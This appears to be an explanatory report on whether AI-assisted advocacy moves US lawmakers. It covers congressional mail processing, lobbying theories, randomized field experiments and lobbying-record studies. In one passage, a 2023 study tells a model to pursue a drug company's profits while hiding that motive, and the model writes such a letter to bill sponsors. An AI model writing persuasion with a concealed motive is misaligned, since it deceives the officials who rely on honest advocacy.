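# AI-assisted advocacy toward lawmakers: does it work, and is it legitimate?

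## How advocacy reaches a lawmaker and where AI enters

AI-assisted advocacy means using an AI system to write, tailor, target or deliver part of a message intended to influence a public decision. The system is usually a large language model, which produces text in response to written requests and powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Examples include a citizen asking a chatbot to draft a letter to a senator and a trade association using software to read every new bill and write to the sponsors.

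Before AI, lobbyists drafted bills, campaign groups supplied letters for their supporters to sign, and lawmakers' staff wrote the replies. AI makes all of this work cheaper. Ken Ward, head of the US House of Representatives' in-house technology team, told a December 2025 hearing that citizens and advocacy groups were already using AI to reach and influence Congress (Committee on House Administration, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, 2026).

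There is a gap in the evidence on whether AI-assisted advocacy toward lawmakers works. Most experiments on lawmakers predate current AI, and most experiments with AI measure its effect on members of the public, who do not vote on bills. How far either kind of evidence applies depends on how messages reach lawmakers. The account below is mainly about the US Congress.

### The routes to a lawmaker

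In direct lobbying, an advocate or organisation makes its case to a lawmaker or, far more often, the lawmaker's staff. A typical meeting lasts 15 to 30 minutes, and the visitor leaves behind a one- or two-page summary. House members can employ no more than 18 full-time staff, split between Washington and the home district. A few legislative assistants therefore have to cover every subject the House votes on, and they may be glad to meet a visitor who has already researched one of them.

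Constituent contact is a letter, email, call or visit from someone the lawmaker represents. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, the political scientist Michael Neblo (2025) reported a survey of 1,001 US adults in which about 22% said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. Neblo thinks the true figure is nearer one in seven, because people overstate their civic activity and active people are more likely to answer surveys. Most people who make contact use low-effort digital channels such as email and online petition forms. At the December hearing where Neblo also testified, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, Beth Noveck, put phone calls to Congress at more than 81 million a year, or roughly 150,000 for each of its 535 voting members.

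Grassroots lobbying is an organised effort to get citizens to contact their lawmakers. Typically, a group emails its supporters a link to a prewritten letter, and each supporter adds a name and address and presses send. The result is a form letter, a single text written by an organiser and sent by many people. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies and advises congressional offices, argues that advocacy groups favour such quick, easily counted tactics even though the results seldom add much to policy debate. Staff receive campaign mail in the same queue as mail from citizens acting alone. A campaign becomes astroturfing, which a later section covers, when organisers hide their role or invent the senders.

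A committee invites witnesses to testify at a hearing. Each witness submits a written statement and speaks for about five minutes, and then members take turns asking questions. The December hearing had four witnesses and, according to the transcript, four members of Congress attended. Testimony therefore reaches few lawmakers directly, but they tend to be the ones with power over the subject. The written statements also stay on the public record for staff and journalists to use.

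### What happens to one email

Suppose a woman in Ohio emails her House member to ask for a vote in favour of a bill on AI testing. Her message goes into the office's correspondence management system, a database supplied by one of a few approved vendors. Staff or software first check her address, because offices work for their own district and give little weight to mail from outside it. They also separate requests for help, such as with a late veterans' benefit, from opinions about policy. Caseworkers handle the requests, and her email is grouped with the policy opinions.

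The best description of the next steps predates the AI boom. For *Managing constituent correspondence*, the political scientist Claire Abernathy surveyed and interviewed staff in 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014. About 95% of the offices recorded every letter and email, 79% recorded phone calls, and only 9% recorded Facebook messages. When logging a contact, 89% tagged the issue, but only 65% noted which side the constituent took. In more than a third of offices, the database might show that the woman in Ohio wrote about AI but not that she supported the bill.

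Interns, staff assistants and legislative correspondents, the junior employees who answer policy mail, do most of this logging. They group her email with others on the same subject. Staff estimates of the share of incoming messages that are form letters range from about two-thirds to 90%. Junior staff count these more than they read them. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, which draws on a survey of staff in 26 offices, describes log entries as brief as "Pro/Con" and a bill number. LegBranch's *Are some constituent communications more likely to receive high-level attention?* explains that offices sort their mail so that the messages they consider most important reach senior staff or the member. A striking personal story has a better chance of reaching them than a form letter does.

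The count then goes into a mail report, an internal summary that most offices produce weekly. Among the offices Abernathy studied, 34% listed every issue constituents had raised, 49% listed only the top ones, and 17% listed none. Only nine offices said they split the counts into for and against. The chief of staff sees the report in about three-quarters of offices, and the member in only about half. So a campaign's 300 emails may reach the lawmaker as "AI: third most common topic this week", or not at all.

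The last step is the reply. If the office has a letter on the subject, a correspondent sends it; if not, someone drafts a new one for a senior aide to approve. A former head of the Congressional Management Foundation, writing in Roll Call (2025), recalled interns in the early 1980s copying answers from an alphabetical binder of the member's positions. By 2024 the same writer was discussing with House staff how AI could help write replies. Ward (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, told the subcommittee that generative AI was already helping offices draft form letters, although each office still analysed trends in its mail by hand. Under current House guidance, staff may use a chatbot to draft a reply but may not give it the constituent's identity, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*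 (2026). Most of the staff interviewed said they did not know the rules.

Ward's proposals would change the weak middle of this process more than its end. Ward imagines a legislative assistant receiving a colleague's request to cosponsor a bill, with an attached note that more than 500 constituents have written in about the topic and a breakdown of their views. If the House built that, a tally that now often goes no further than a weekly report would reach the office as it decides whether to cosponsor. Mass contact might then matter more than the older studies suggest, which would also make fake contact more consequential.

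### The ladder of outcomes

Studies of advocacy measure success in very different places. It helps to think of a ladder:

1. The office replies.
2. The office grants a meeting.
3. The lawmaker makes a public statement.
4. The lawmaker cosponsors a bill, which means formally signing on as a supporter.
5. The lawmaker votes the way the advocate asked.
6. The bill becomes law.

A result on a low rung often doesn't show progress towards the top, partly because different people control different rungs. A correspondent can send a reply and a scheduler can book a meeting without the member having a view on the bill, while party leaders and committee chairs decide whether a vote happens. The stakes also rise. A reply takes a few minutes of staff time, whereas a lawmaker can lose support at home or favour with the party over a vote, so a treatment strong enough to win a reply may be far too weak to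 win a vote.

Selection also makes it hard to tell whether meetings change votes. Offices may grant meetings mainly to people whose cause they already support, so a favorable vote afterward may have had nothing to do with the meeting. For this reason, the next section relies on studies that assign contact at random.

Many draft bills are never introduced, and few become law. The House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers put members' ideas into legal language, prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress (2023–24), while members introduced 10,564, according to the office's testimony cited in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026). That is roughly three drafts for every bill introduced, though some were probably alternative versions of the same bill. A two-year Congress enacts only a few hundred laws.

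A campaign can change votes without changing the law. If it contacts 40 undecided members and raises each one's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60%, a large effect by the standards of this field, it gains four votes on average. Four votes would not save a bill that was going to fail by thirty, but they could be enough to pass one that was going to fail by two. Looking only at final votes also misses some successes, such as when a lobbyist gets a clause deleted in committee.

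Later sections use three statistical terms to report results. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 10% to 15% is five percentage points. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers use it to compare effects across surveys with different scales. An intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of assigning people a treatment, whether or not they received it, so an email to a lawmaker counts even if nobody in the office opened it.

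### Three theories of why contact matters

Political scientists have three main explanations for why a letter or a meeting would change what a lawmaker does, and each leads to a different forecast about AI.

The first is information. Lawmakers act on what they know, and advocates tell them something new, either about policy (what a bill would do to the district's hospitals) or about voters (how many people there care). Lawmakers know less about their voters than one might expect. In a 1963 study, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared House members' beliefs about opinion in their districts with surveys of those districts. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was 0.19 for foreign affairs and 0.17 for social welfare, but 0.63 for civil rights, the most heated issue of the three.

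A personal letter gives a lawmaker's office useful information about voters partly because it takes effort to write. Someone who spends an hour on a page about a bill probably cares about it and may remember the vote at the next election. When a chatbot can write the same page in seconds, the page is much weaker evidence that the sender cares. On this theory, AI-generated text should erode the advantage that personal letters have over form letters, and staff should shift their attention to signals that still take effort, such as a visit. A count of verified constituents should remain more useful, since a chatbot cannot add voters to a district.

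General facts about policy should lose value as something lobbyists can offer, because a lawmaker's office can now look them up without help. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska, while working on a housing bill, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up single-family homes. Facts that no chatbot has, like a local employer's unpublished hiring plans, should keep their value. A lobbyist's reputation for not misleading the office should too, and it may become more valuable if plausible but wrong briefings become common.

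Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed the second theory in a 2006 article, *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. They sought to explain why lobbyists spend much of their time with lawmakers who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to change minds. They argued that lawmakers don't have time to work on every cause they support. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text or a count of likely votes makes it easier for an ally to work on the shared cause, so the ally does more of it without any change of opinion. Lobbying should therefore lead to more bills drafted, amendments offered and colleagues recruited, with little change in how anyone votes.

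AI can help most under this theory, because language models reduce the work of research and drafting. A two-person charity could offer an ally the kind of support that once took a lobbying firm. But the ally's own staff have the same tools, so ordinary outside help may be worth less to them. The help can even backfire. One person who has advised the Office of Legislative Counsel on AI told Politico that its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would need to write them from scratch, as Stan reported. If drafting gets faster but checking doesn't, more drafts mean a longer wait for review, and an advocate who hands over a sloppy bill creates extra work for an ally.

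The third theory is exchange. Lawmakers want to be re-elected, and they favour groups that can supply money, endorsements, volunteers or votes. An explicit trade of money for an official act is bribery, so the theory concerns tacit understandings built over years. AI-written text should matter least under this theory, because a better letter doesn't by itself give a group more money or members to offer. AI would matter indirectly, if it helped a group recruit people who then actually voted, donated or volunteered.

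The theories can all be partly true, but each implies a different pattern that researchers can look for. If advocacy works by informing lawmakers, contact should move those who are undecided or misinformed. If it works as a subsidy, lawmakers who already agree with the group should become more active. If it works as an exchange, groups with something to offer at election time should have more success, especially with lawmakers who fear losing their seats.

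### The tasks AI can take on

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) tested whether an OpenAI model could tell which bills in Congress mattered to which companies. The model was given each bill's title and summary, along with the company's description of its own business. It was right in 75.1% of 485 cases, only slightly better than the 70.9% that always answering "no" would have scored, but OpenAI's previous model was right in only 52.2%.

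The model also wrote to the sponsors of bills it judged relevant. Its first letter for the drug company Alkermes endorsed a bill to negotiate Medicare drug prices, a position the company's lobbyists would be unlikely to take. Nay then instructed the model to pursue the company's profits and to give broader reasons for its proposed changes without revealing the profit motive. The next letter asked that negotiators take the cost of research and marketing into account. Nay did not test whether either letter would persuade anyone. The essay is now mainly of historical interest, although people still dispute whether AI will make lobbying more affordable for citizens and nonprofits, as Nay hoped. Nay tempered that hope by noting that campaign donations are arguably more influential than any writing task.

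By late 2026 AI was doing real work at every stage of the process, some of it for advocates and some for the offices they write to:

- Drafting one citizen's letter. About half the emails to one Labour MP's office in the United Kingdom now involve AI in some form, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload*, which relayed a report in The Guardian in November 2026. That is a single office, and its emails need not all be about policy.
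- Drafting legislation. Both congressional staff and outside groups use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, in the Politico reporting that Stan summarised.
- Writing summaries and briefings. In summer 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida pasted a chatbot's answer, timestamp included, into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill. Luna's response was that most staff use it.
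- Preparing hearings. A Republican aide told the Post that a subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses and to help write the members' questions. An advocate who wants to testify may therefore need to be someone a chatbot would think of.
- Condensing many people's views. After thousands of career civil servants left the US government in early 2025, the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures adopt technology, and four partners collected dozens of accounts from people with experience inside the agencies. An AI tool turned them into three interactive reports, as a model for how congressional committees could gather evidence cheaply.
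- Tracking bills. A communications director in one House office, with no background in coding, built an AI bot that watches the House Clerk's and Majority Leader's websites, alerts staff to updates and summarises bills.
- Running the whole sequence. An AI agent is software that carries out a task of many steps without a person approving each one, so it could in principle spot a bill, work out whom it affects, write to the relevant offices and follow up.

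There is little public evidence on how advocates use AI agents. Aubrey Wilson, managing director of the POPVOX Foundation, told congressional staff in a spring 2026 newsletter that lobbyists and advocacy groups were already using agents for constituent outreach, policy monitoring and bill tracking, but she named no organisation and gave no figures. According to the same newsletter, neither the House nor the Senate had formally approved agents for internal use. An advocacy group could therefore automate an entire campaign while the office receiving it still relied on interns, a database and a chatbot for replies.

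## Field experiments on what changes lawmakers' positions

Lawmakers' offices choose whom to meet, so in a field experiment researchers randomly pick which sitting lawmakers an advocate contacts by letter, call or briefing. They leave the rest alone as a control group and compare what the two groups do afterwards. With enough lawmakers, the groups should start out alike, so a large difference between them later is probably due to the contact.

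Few field experiments have tested what changes lawmakers' positions. Most took place in US state legislatures, and humans did all the writing and talking. (A later section covers an experiment with AI-written letters.) These studies are still the best evidence on whether contact of any kind changes what a lawmaker does.

### Emails and calls from constituents

The best-known experiment took place during a campaign for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, worked with the American Cancer Society and randomly chose which legislators its supporters would email. Bergan stressed in Bridge Michigan's *Want tougher gun laws?* that these were real constituents writing about a real bill. According to *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020), a review for the education campaign group 50CAN, the study covered 120 of the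 state's 424 legislators and tracked two pivotal votes. Bergan (2023) reports in *Ask the expert* that the emails raised support by an estimated 20 percentage points.

That is a large effect for such a small treatment. Targeted legislators received about three emails each, probably form letters, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Three emails may have more influence in New Hampshire than elsewhere because each legislator there represents only about 3,000 people.

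The estimate is also imprecise. If Bergan split the 120 legislators evenly, and half of each group would have voted yes anyway, the margin of error would be about 18 points either side. An observed gap of 20 points would then fit a true effect anywhere from 2 to 38 points. Adjusting for party and past votes can narrow that range, but 20 points is still a rough estimate.

Bergan and Richard Cole ran a second experiment in 2011, this time with phone calls, during a campaign for a Michigan bill that would make every school district adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned people in the chosen districts, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm connected anyone who agreed to the legislator's phone line. The study included all 148 state legislators. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each targeted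 legislator over two weeks, and none to the control group. Bergan reports that targeted legislators were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill on the final vote.

More calls did not increase the effect, which was, if anything, slightly weaker in the 65-call group than in the other two. But with only 148 legislators split four ways, the experiment could detect only a very large difference. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear so little from constituents about most bills that a few calls are enough. Another possibility is that legislators no longer read much into the number of calls because technology has made mass contact cheap, as *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) argues.

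Bergan and Cole also tested whether the calls' effect varied by legislators' party, gender, ideology, closeness of the last election and six other characteristics. Only party made a statistically significant difference, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for running ten tests. Why the calls worked therefore remains unclear. If legislators responded because they feared losing their seats, the effect should have been stronger in close districts, but the sample was too small to rule out such a difference.

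Whether a caller is a constituent may matter. In an experiment by Yan (2020), a call from an interest group's staffer made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports some evidence that calls from constituents did persuade legislators.

More recent evidence from New Hampshire is less encouraging about mass contact. Anyone can register an opinion on a state House bill online, and Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* reports more than 170,000 sign-ins in 2025, an average of 179 per bill. The organisation's staff have heard legislators say that their colleagues disregard online submissions. This is hearsay, and a sign-in is less personal than an email to one's own representative. Still, if legislators do ignore 179 sign-ins on a typical bill, it would be unwise to expect three emails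 to produce a 20-point effect today.

Lawmakers also discount constituents who disagree with them. Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes showed state and local policymakers a hypothetical letter for or against a controversial policy and asked them to rate its writer. Policymakers rated the writer as less knowledgeable when they disagreed with the letter. Bergan, with Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan, found the same among local officials reading an email about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the email also rated its writer as less sincere and less representative of the community, and were more inclined to suspect it was a form letter.

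Bergan's team then tried two remedies. In one version of the email, the writer claimed to have read a lot about the topic, and in another, the writer summarised and cited a study. The citation did more to convince officials that the writer understood the issue, and it did not make the writer seem less sincere or less typical. The officials were rating imaginary people, so the results don't show that a citation changes anyone's vote. Citations may lose their value once chatbots add them to most letters.

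### Telling lawmakers what their district thinks

If lawmakers misjudge their districts as badly as Miller and Stokes found in 1963, an advocate might do better to bring them a good survey than a pile of letters. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in summer 2008. They sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

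Unlike a lobbying campaign, a survey can push a legislator either way. The survey in New Mexico gave members a new reason to vote for the spending if their district liked it and against it if their district didn't. The experiment is good evidence that legislators respond to what they learn about their voters, but weaker evidence that an advocate can get a particular answer from them, since the survey results may not support the advocate's position.

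For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2020), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 US legislators to look at an online dashboard of constituent opinion on several policies. Despite a lot of outreach, only 11% opened it, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards about what their constituents thought.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Butler and Nickerson sent the numbers to legislators, whereas Kalla and Porter asked busy people to look them up. The New Mexico survey dealt with one package of proposals that legislators were about to vote on, and probably few of them had firm ideas about local opinion on it. The dashboard covered prominent issues on which a legislator has probably had years to form an impression of the voters. Butler and Nickerson also looked at votes, while Kalla and Porter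 looked at the accuracy of beliefs.

My best guess would be that timing and effort explain most of it, but no experiment has varied them separately.

### Briefings from staff and lobbyists

Lobbyists often say they offer expertise. The most encouraging evidence that expertise moves legislators comes from Zelizer (2018), *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*. Zelizer worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in an unnamed Southern state, and described briefing about 75 legislators in person in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Random assignment determined which legislators received research on which pending bills. The research raised the share of legislators cosponsoring a bill by about 5 percentage points, a 60% increase from an average of less than 10%. When the research was critical of one bill, both cosponsorship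 and votes in favour fell.

Camp and colleagues then tested whether lobbyists could do the same, in four experiments with three lobbyists. The first, in March 2016, involved 81 of the 99 members of the same Southern legislature's lower house and 16 bills meant to help veterans. Lawmakers had reasons to oppose some of the bills. One would have cut income tax for disabled veterans at the state's expense, and business groups opposed another that encouraged paid time off on Veterans Day.

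Two people gave the briefings, each to a different random set of legislators. One was a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature, attended meetings of its Veterans Caucus and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. The other was a caucus staffer. Both gave the same policy information face to face and covered four bills per legislator. The advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, and the staffer met 25 of 29.

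In the raw results, legislators cosponsored a given bill 16.3% of the time in the control condition, 13.5% with a briefing from the advocate, and 26.7% with one from the staffer. The same facts appear to have raised cosponsorship by about ten percentage points when they came from the staffer, but not when they came from the advocate.

Much of that ten-point gain was due to chance. Two of the 16 bills were popular even with legislators who had received no briefing, and those two happened to come up unusually often in the staffer's briefings. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of legislators cosponsor each of the two popular bills and 10% cosponsor each of the other 14, for an average of about 16%. If the popular bills then make up a quarter of the staffer's briefings instead of an eighth, the staffer's average will be 22.5% even if the briefings have no effect. When Camp and colleagues corrected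 for the imbalance by comparing support for the same bill with and without a briefing, the staffer's effect fell to 4.0 percentage points.

Even that figure is uncertain. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary across repeated random draws of the groups, was 3.1 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10. The advocate's adjusted effect was a loss of 1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The staffer's effect was about 5 points higher than the advocate's, but the standard error of that difference is nearly 4 points by a rough calculation, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

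Camp and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the information worked when it came from the staffer, partly because 4 points is close to Zelizer's earlier result. But they say the earlier study used the same staffer, and Zelizer recalls giving those briefings in person, so the staffer may well have been one of the researchers. In that case, the two results are less independent than they look, and neither is good evidence of how legislators treat an ordinary aide.

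The other three experiments took place in a large, well-staffed Northern legislature. Lobbyists for colleges asked legislators to tweet their support for student aid or for grants towards campus buildings. The table gives Camp and colleagues' results for lobbyists in all four experiments.

| Experiment | Lobbyist | Legislators | Measure of support | Control | Lobbied | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
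|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016, South | Citizen advocate for veterans | 81 | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| May 2016, North | A college's in-house lobbyist | 210 | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| January 2017, North | The same lobbyist | 206 | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| March 2018, North | President of a college trade association | 196 | Tweeting | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

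In 2016 and 2017, the college's lobbyist asked every legislator in the experiment to tweet, and a randomly chosen group also received a one-page research report. The researchers detected no additional effect from the report, and sending it in both years did no better than sending it in one. In 2018, the control group heard nothing from the trade association's president, which made that experiment a fairer test of lobbying as a whole. But no legislator in either group tweeted, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

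Tweets are a narrow measure of success, although the college's lobbyist said they would be a big win. One legislator wrote back to report being "on board" and talking to the chair of the higher education committee, which is arguably worth more than a tweet. The contacts also came late, when the content of the bills was largely settled. Counting public endorsements at that stage would miss most of the help to allies that Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory describes.

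*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021) used experiments in a very different setting, 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, to test whether research changes officials' beliefs and policies. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard them. In a second experiment, telling mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

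The Brazilian result shows that officials can act on research, but the conditions were unusually good. Reminder letters are simple, they bring in money, and a mayor can introduce them without winning a vote against organised opponents. The people presenting the evidence also had no client, whereas a legislator who gets a one-page report with a college's logo on it knows that the college wants the funding.

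When one legislator does change position, others may follow. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, drew this conclusion from two field experiments in a state legislature, where members work closely together and take cues from one another. An advocate who persuades a well-connected member may therefore gain more than one vote. This influence can also make a briefing look less effective than it was, because members of the control group who copy briefed colleagues shrink the gap between the groups.

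### Meals, donors and getting a meeting

*Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez, Sadhwani and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the location of a lobbyist's meeting matters. A lobbying firm working with the researchers randomly divided California legislators into three groups. It asked one group to meet in their Capitol offices and another to meet in a local restaurant, and did not request a meeting with the third. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support the same state policy and post about it on social media.

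*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, published in Good Authority, reports that public support for the policy was more than 25 percentage points higher among legislators in the restaurant group than in either other group. Camp and colleagues, citing the same experiment, give the effect as 12 points. The lower figure might be an average over everyone the firm invited, and the higher one an estimate for those who came. But according to the Good Authority article, most invitees accepted, so the two figures should then be closer. With 120 legislators in three groups, 12 points is about five people and 25 points is about ten.

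The restaurant meetings worked best on legislators who already leaned towards the group's position. So the meals may have prompted sympathetic legislators to post something rather than changed opponents' minds. One of the four researchers is a partner in a lobbying firm, and such firms benefit from evidence that lobbying works.

Advocates have to get a meeting before any of this matters, and campaign donations help them get one. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) describe an experiment in which CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, sought meetings with 191 House members to win support for a bill to ban a chemical. The 191 were everyone in one party who had not already cosponsored the bill. In each district, around a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns were lined up to attend. The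 email requesting the meeting was randomly assigned to call them either local constituents or local campaign donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times more often when the email mentioned donations, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

Kalla and Broockman point out that the offices had no reason to recognise these donors or to connect them with large gifts, and that bigger donors presumably get meetings even more easily. They acknowledge that an office might instead have taken the mention of donations as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. The result concerns who gets a meeting, and it doesn't show that anyone who took the meeting went on to support the ban.

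Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that money hardly mattered in getting a meeting. Michelle Chin and two colleagues asked 69 House schedulers and senior staff to fill in a mock diary for their boss. Being a constituent improved a visitor's chances, but a link to a political action committee, which raises and gives out campaign money, did not. Magee describes a follow-up with 96 staff that again found that being a constituent mattered most. Staff may have given the respectable answer when no real meeting was at stake. The laboratory and CREDO findings can also both be true, because everyone CREDO put forward was a constituent, so its experiment tested the added effect of being a donor.

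Lawmakers respond differently to different people even when the request is trivial. Butler and Broockman emailed 4,859 state legislators asking for help registering to vote. Legislators answered 60.5% of the emails signed Jake Mueller and 55.3% of those signed DeShawn Jackson. In a similar study by Mendez and Grose in 14 states, the reply rates were 50.4% for Jacob Smith and 44.3% for Santiago Rodriguez. In Wiener's *Getting a High Heel in the Door*, female state legislators were twice as likely as their male colleagues to answer a simple meeting request from a women's issue group.

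Even a warm reply can mislead an advocate. In another experiment that Magee summarises, Grose and other colleagues sent all 100 US senators letters on both sides of the immigration debate, staggered over eight weeks. Of the 86 senators who answered at least once, 56 answered both letters. They were nearly twice as likely to mention something they had done for immigration when answering the letter that supported it. The senators had chosen which parts of their record to mention without changing their position, so an advocate would be wrong to count the friendly replies as progress.

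### Does the source matter more than the content?

Together, these experiments suggest that the sender of a message and their relationship with the lawmaker matter more than its content. If so, AI can help advocates less than its fluency suggests, because a language model can improve a message but cannot make its sender a constituent, a donor or a trusted colleague.

The CREDO experiment supports this best. The requests all concerned the same bill and the same kind of people, but describing those people as donors tripled their access to senior officials. Yan's results also support it, since a call from a constituent apparently mattered more than a call from an interest group. The comparison between the staffer and the veterans' advocate seems to be the most direct test because both used the same information, but the adjusted estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence.

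The advocate's briefings produced no detectable gain, even though he knew the legislators, went to their caucus meetings and had many of the advantages that lobbyists spend years acquiring. This is some evidence against the view that relationships are the key to changing lawmakers' positions. The California experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because it varied the place of a meeting, and a single dinner is hardly enough to build a relationship.

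Content clearly mattered in other studies. The New Mexico survey moved votes towards what each district wanted, and Zelizer's critical research lowered support for a bill while the other research raised it. A legislator who considered only the messenger would have reacted the same way to both. In these cases and in Brazil, officials learned something they probably didn't know from someone who wasn't lobbying for a client.

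When a constituent contacts a lawmaker, the source of the message is part of its content. A call to a legislator in Michigan conveyed one important fact, that a voter in the district wanted the bill. That fact depended on who was calling, so a better script could not have replaced it. This is a reason to expect more from AI that finds and recruits real constituents than from AI that polishes their messages.

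A good argument from an interested party seems to add little late in the process, but news about voters, or evidence from someone without an obvious stake, can sometimes change what a lawmaker does.

### How far these results carry

All of this evidence comes from small samples, which are a particular problem when an experiment reports a large effect. In the earlier example of 120 legislators split evenly, if emails really added 5 points, the study would usually find nothing conclusive. It would pass the usual statistical test only if luck pushed the estimate up to about 18 points or more, so any significant result from a study that size is likely to be an exaggeration. The number of large effects that can exist at once is also limited because, as Camp and colleagues note, party leaders, lobbyists, journalists and constituents all press on the same legislator, and they can't all have 20-point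 effects on every bill.

Most of the bills also drew little public attention. Michigan legislators had little media coverage of bullying to guide them, and their parties had not taken clear positions on it. Bergan expects smaller effects on more publicised and polarising issues. A phone call is less likely to sway a legislator who already knows what party leaders and regular donors want.

Congress is a harder target than a state legislature. Three emails in a New Hampshire district of 3,000 people are proportional to about 760 in a US House district, which has roughly 760,000 residents. Even 760 might not stand out, since *Writing Your Representatives* cites Abernathy's figure of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week for a congressional office in 2013 and adds a guess that the number has since doubled. No experiment has tested whether a campaign scaled up this way would have the same effect on a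 member of Congress.

Almost all the experiments also tested a single contact or a short burst of contacts. Professional lobbyists say that their influence comes from years of being useful. Testing this would require randomly choosing which legislators they spend those years helping, and few lobbyists would agree to that. In Camp and colleagues' second experiment, the college's lobbyist insisted on contacting all of a handful of party leaders rather than letting them be randomly assigned. The 2018 experiment also excluded chamber leaders and the holders of key committee posts. The evidence is therefore thinnest for the legislators who decide whether a bill gets a vote.

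## What lobbying records, hearings and staff surveys show

Researchers use disclosure records, hearing transcripts and surveys of congressional staff to study the years of ordinary lobbying that experiments miss. These sources cover far more bills and people than any experiment has. But because the lobbying was not randomly assigned, they are better for showing who was active and what happened next than why it happened. Nearly all of this evidence concerns human advocates in the United States.

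### Lobbying and the fate of bills

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington from 1999 to 2002. They found only a weak link between a side's resources and whether it got what it wanted. Drutman (2010) writes in *Lobbying Yields Nothing?* that lobbyists succeeded 40% of the time. Drutman thought this rate was astonishing in a city where it is hard to get anything done, although a New York Times blog had summed up Baumgartner's book as "Lobbying Often Yields Nothing".

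Both readings leave out the lobbyists who want to keep the existing policy. If a hospital group asks for a new rule, insurers oppose it and Congress does nothing, the insurers' lobbyists have succeeded. Most important issues have organised groups on both sides, so a stalemate is a win for whoever prefers the existing policy. That advantage is large but shrinks over time, since Baumgartner and colleagues saw policy change on significantly more issues after four years than after two.

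Money can matter in lobbying even though resources and results are only weakly linked. Suppose a million dollars of lobbying raises a bill's chance of passing by ten points, and a million dollars against it lowers the chance by ten. If both sides spend the money, the bill's chance doesn't change, and a researcher comparing expensive fights with cheap ones will see no pattern. But either side would lose ten points if it alone stopped spending. Drutman makes a similar point, that entering a fight can be expensive even when outspending your opponent doesn't buy victory.

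Lobbying can also look more effective than it is, because groups choose which bills to work on. In a hypothetical set of 100 bills, 50 are popular and have an 80% chance of passing, while the other 50 are long shots with a 10% chance. Lobbying has no effect, but groups prefer bills that are likely to pass, so they work on 40 of the popular bills and 10 of the long shots. About 66% of the bills they lobby for will pass, compared with 24% of the rest. Comparing how individual lawmakers vote has the same problem if, as Hall and Deardorff argue, lobbyists spend much of their time with lawmakers who already agree with them. And if a group hires more lobbyists only when it is losing, lobbying will seem to hurt its chances.

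Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin require organisations to report which bills they lobby on and which side they take, information that Congress doesn't collect. Butler and Miller (2022) used these records in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* and found that lobbying predicted what happened to a bill, especially when the lobbying was against it. They found no sign that lobbyists were winning over the committee members who handled each bill, but lobbying strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda.

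That pattern makes sense, since opponents need to stop a bill at only one of the stages it must pass. It could also explain why the lobbyists in Camp and colleagues' experiments achieved so little late in the process. But the pattern is still a prediction rather than a proven effect, because a committee chair may shelve a bill for being unpopular, and that unpopularity may also have drawn the opponents. If the effect is real, AI that reads every new bill might help a small group more than AI that writes its letters, because the group would learn of a bill it opposes before anyone scheduled a hearing.

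### Connections and expertise

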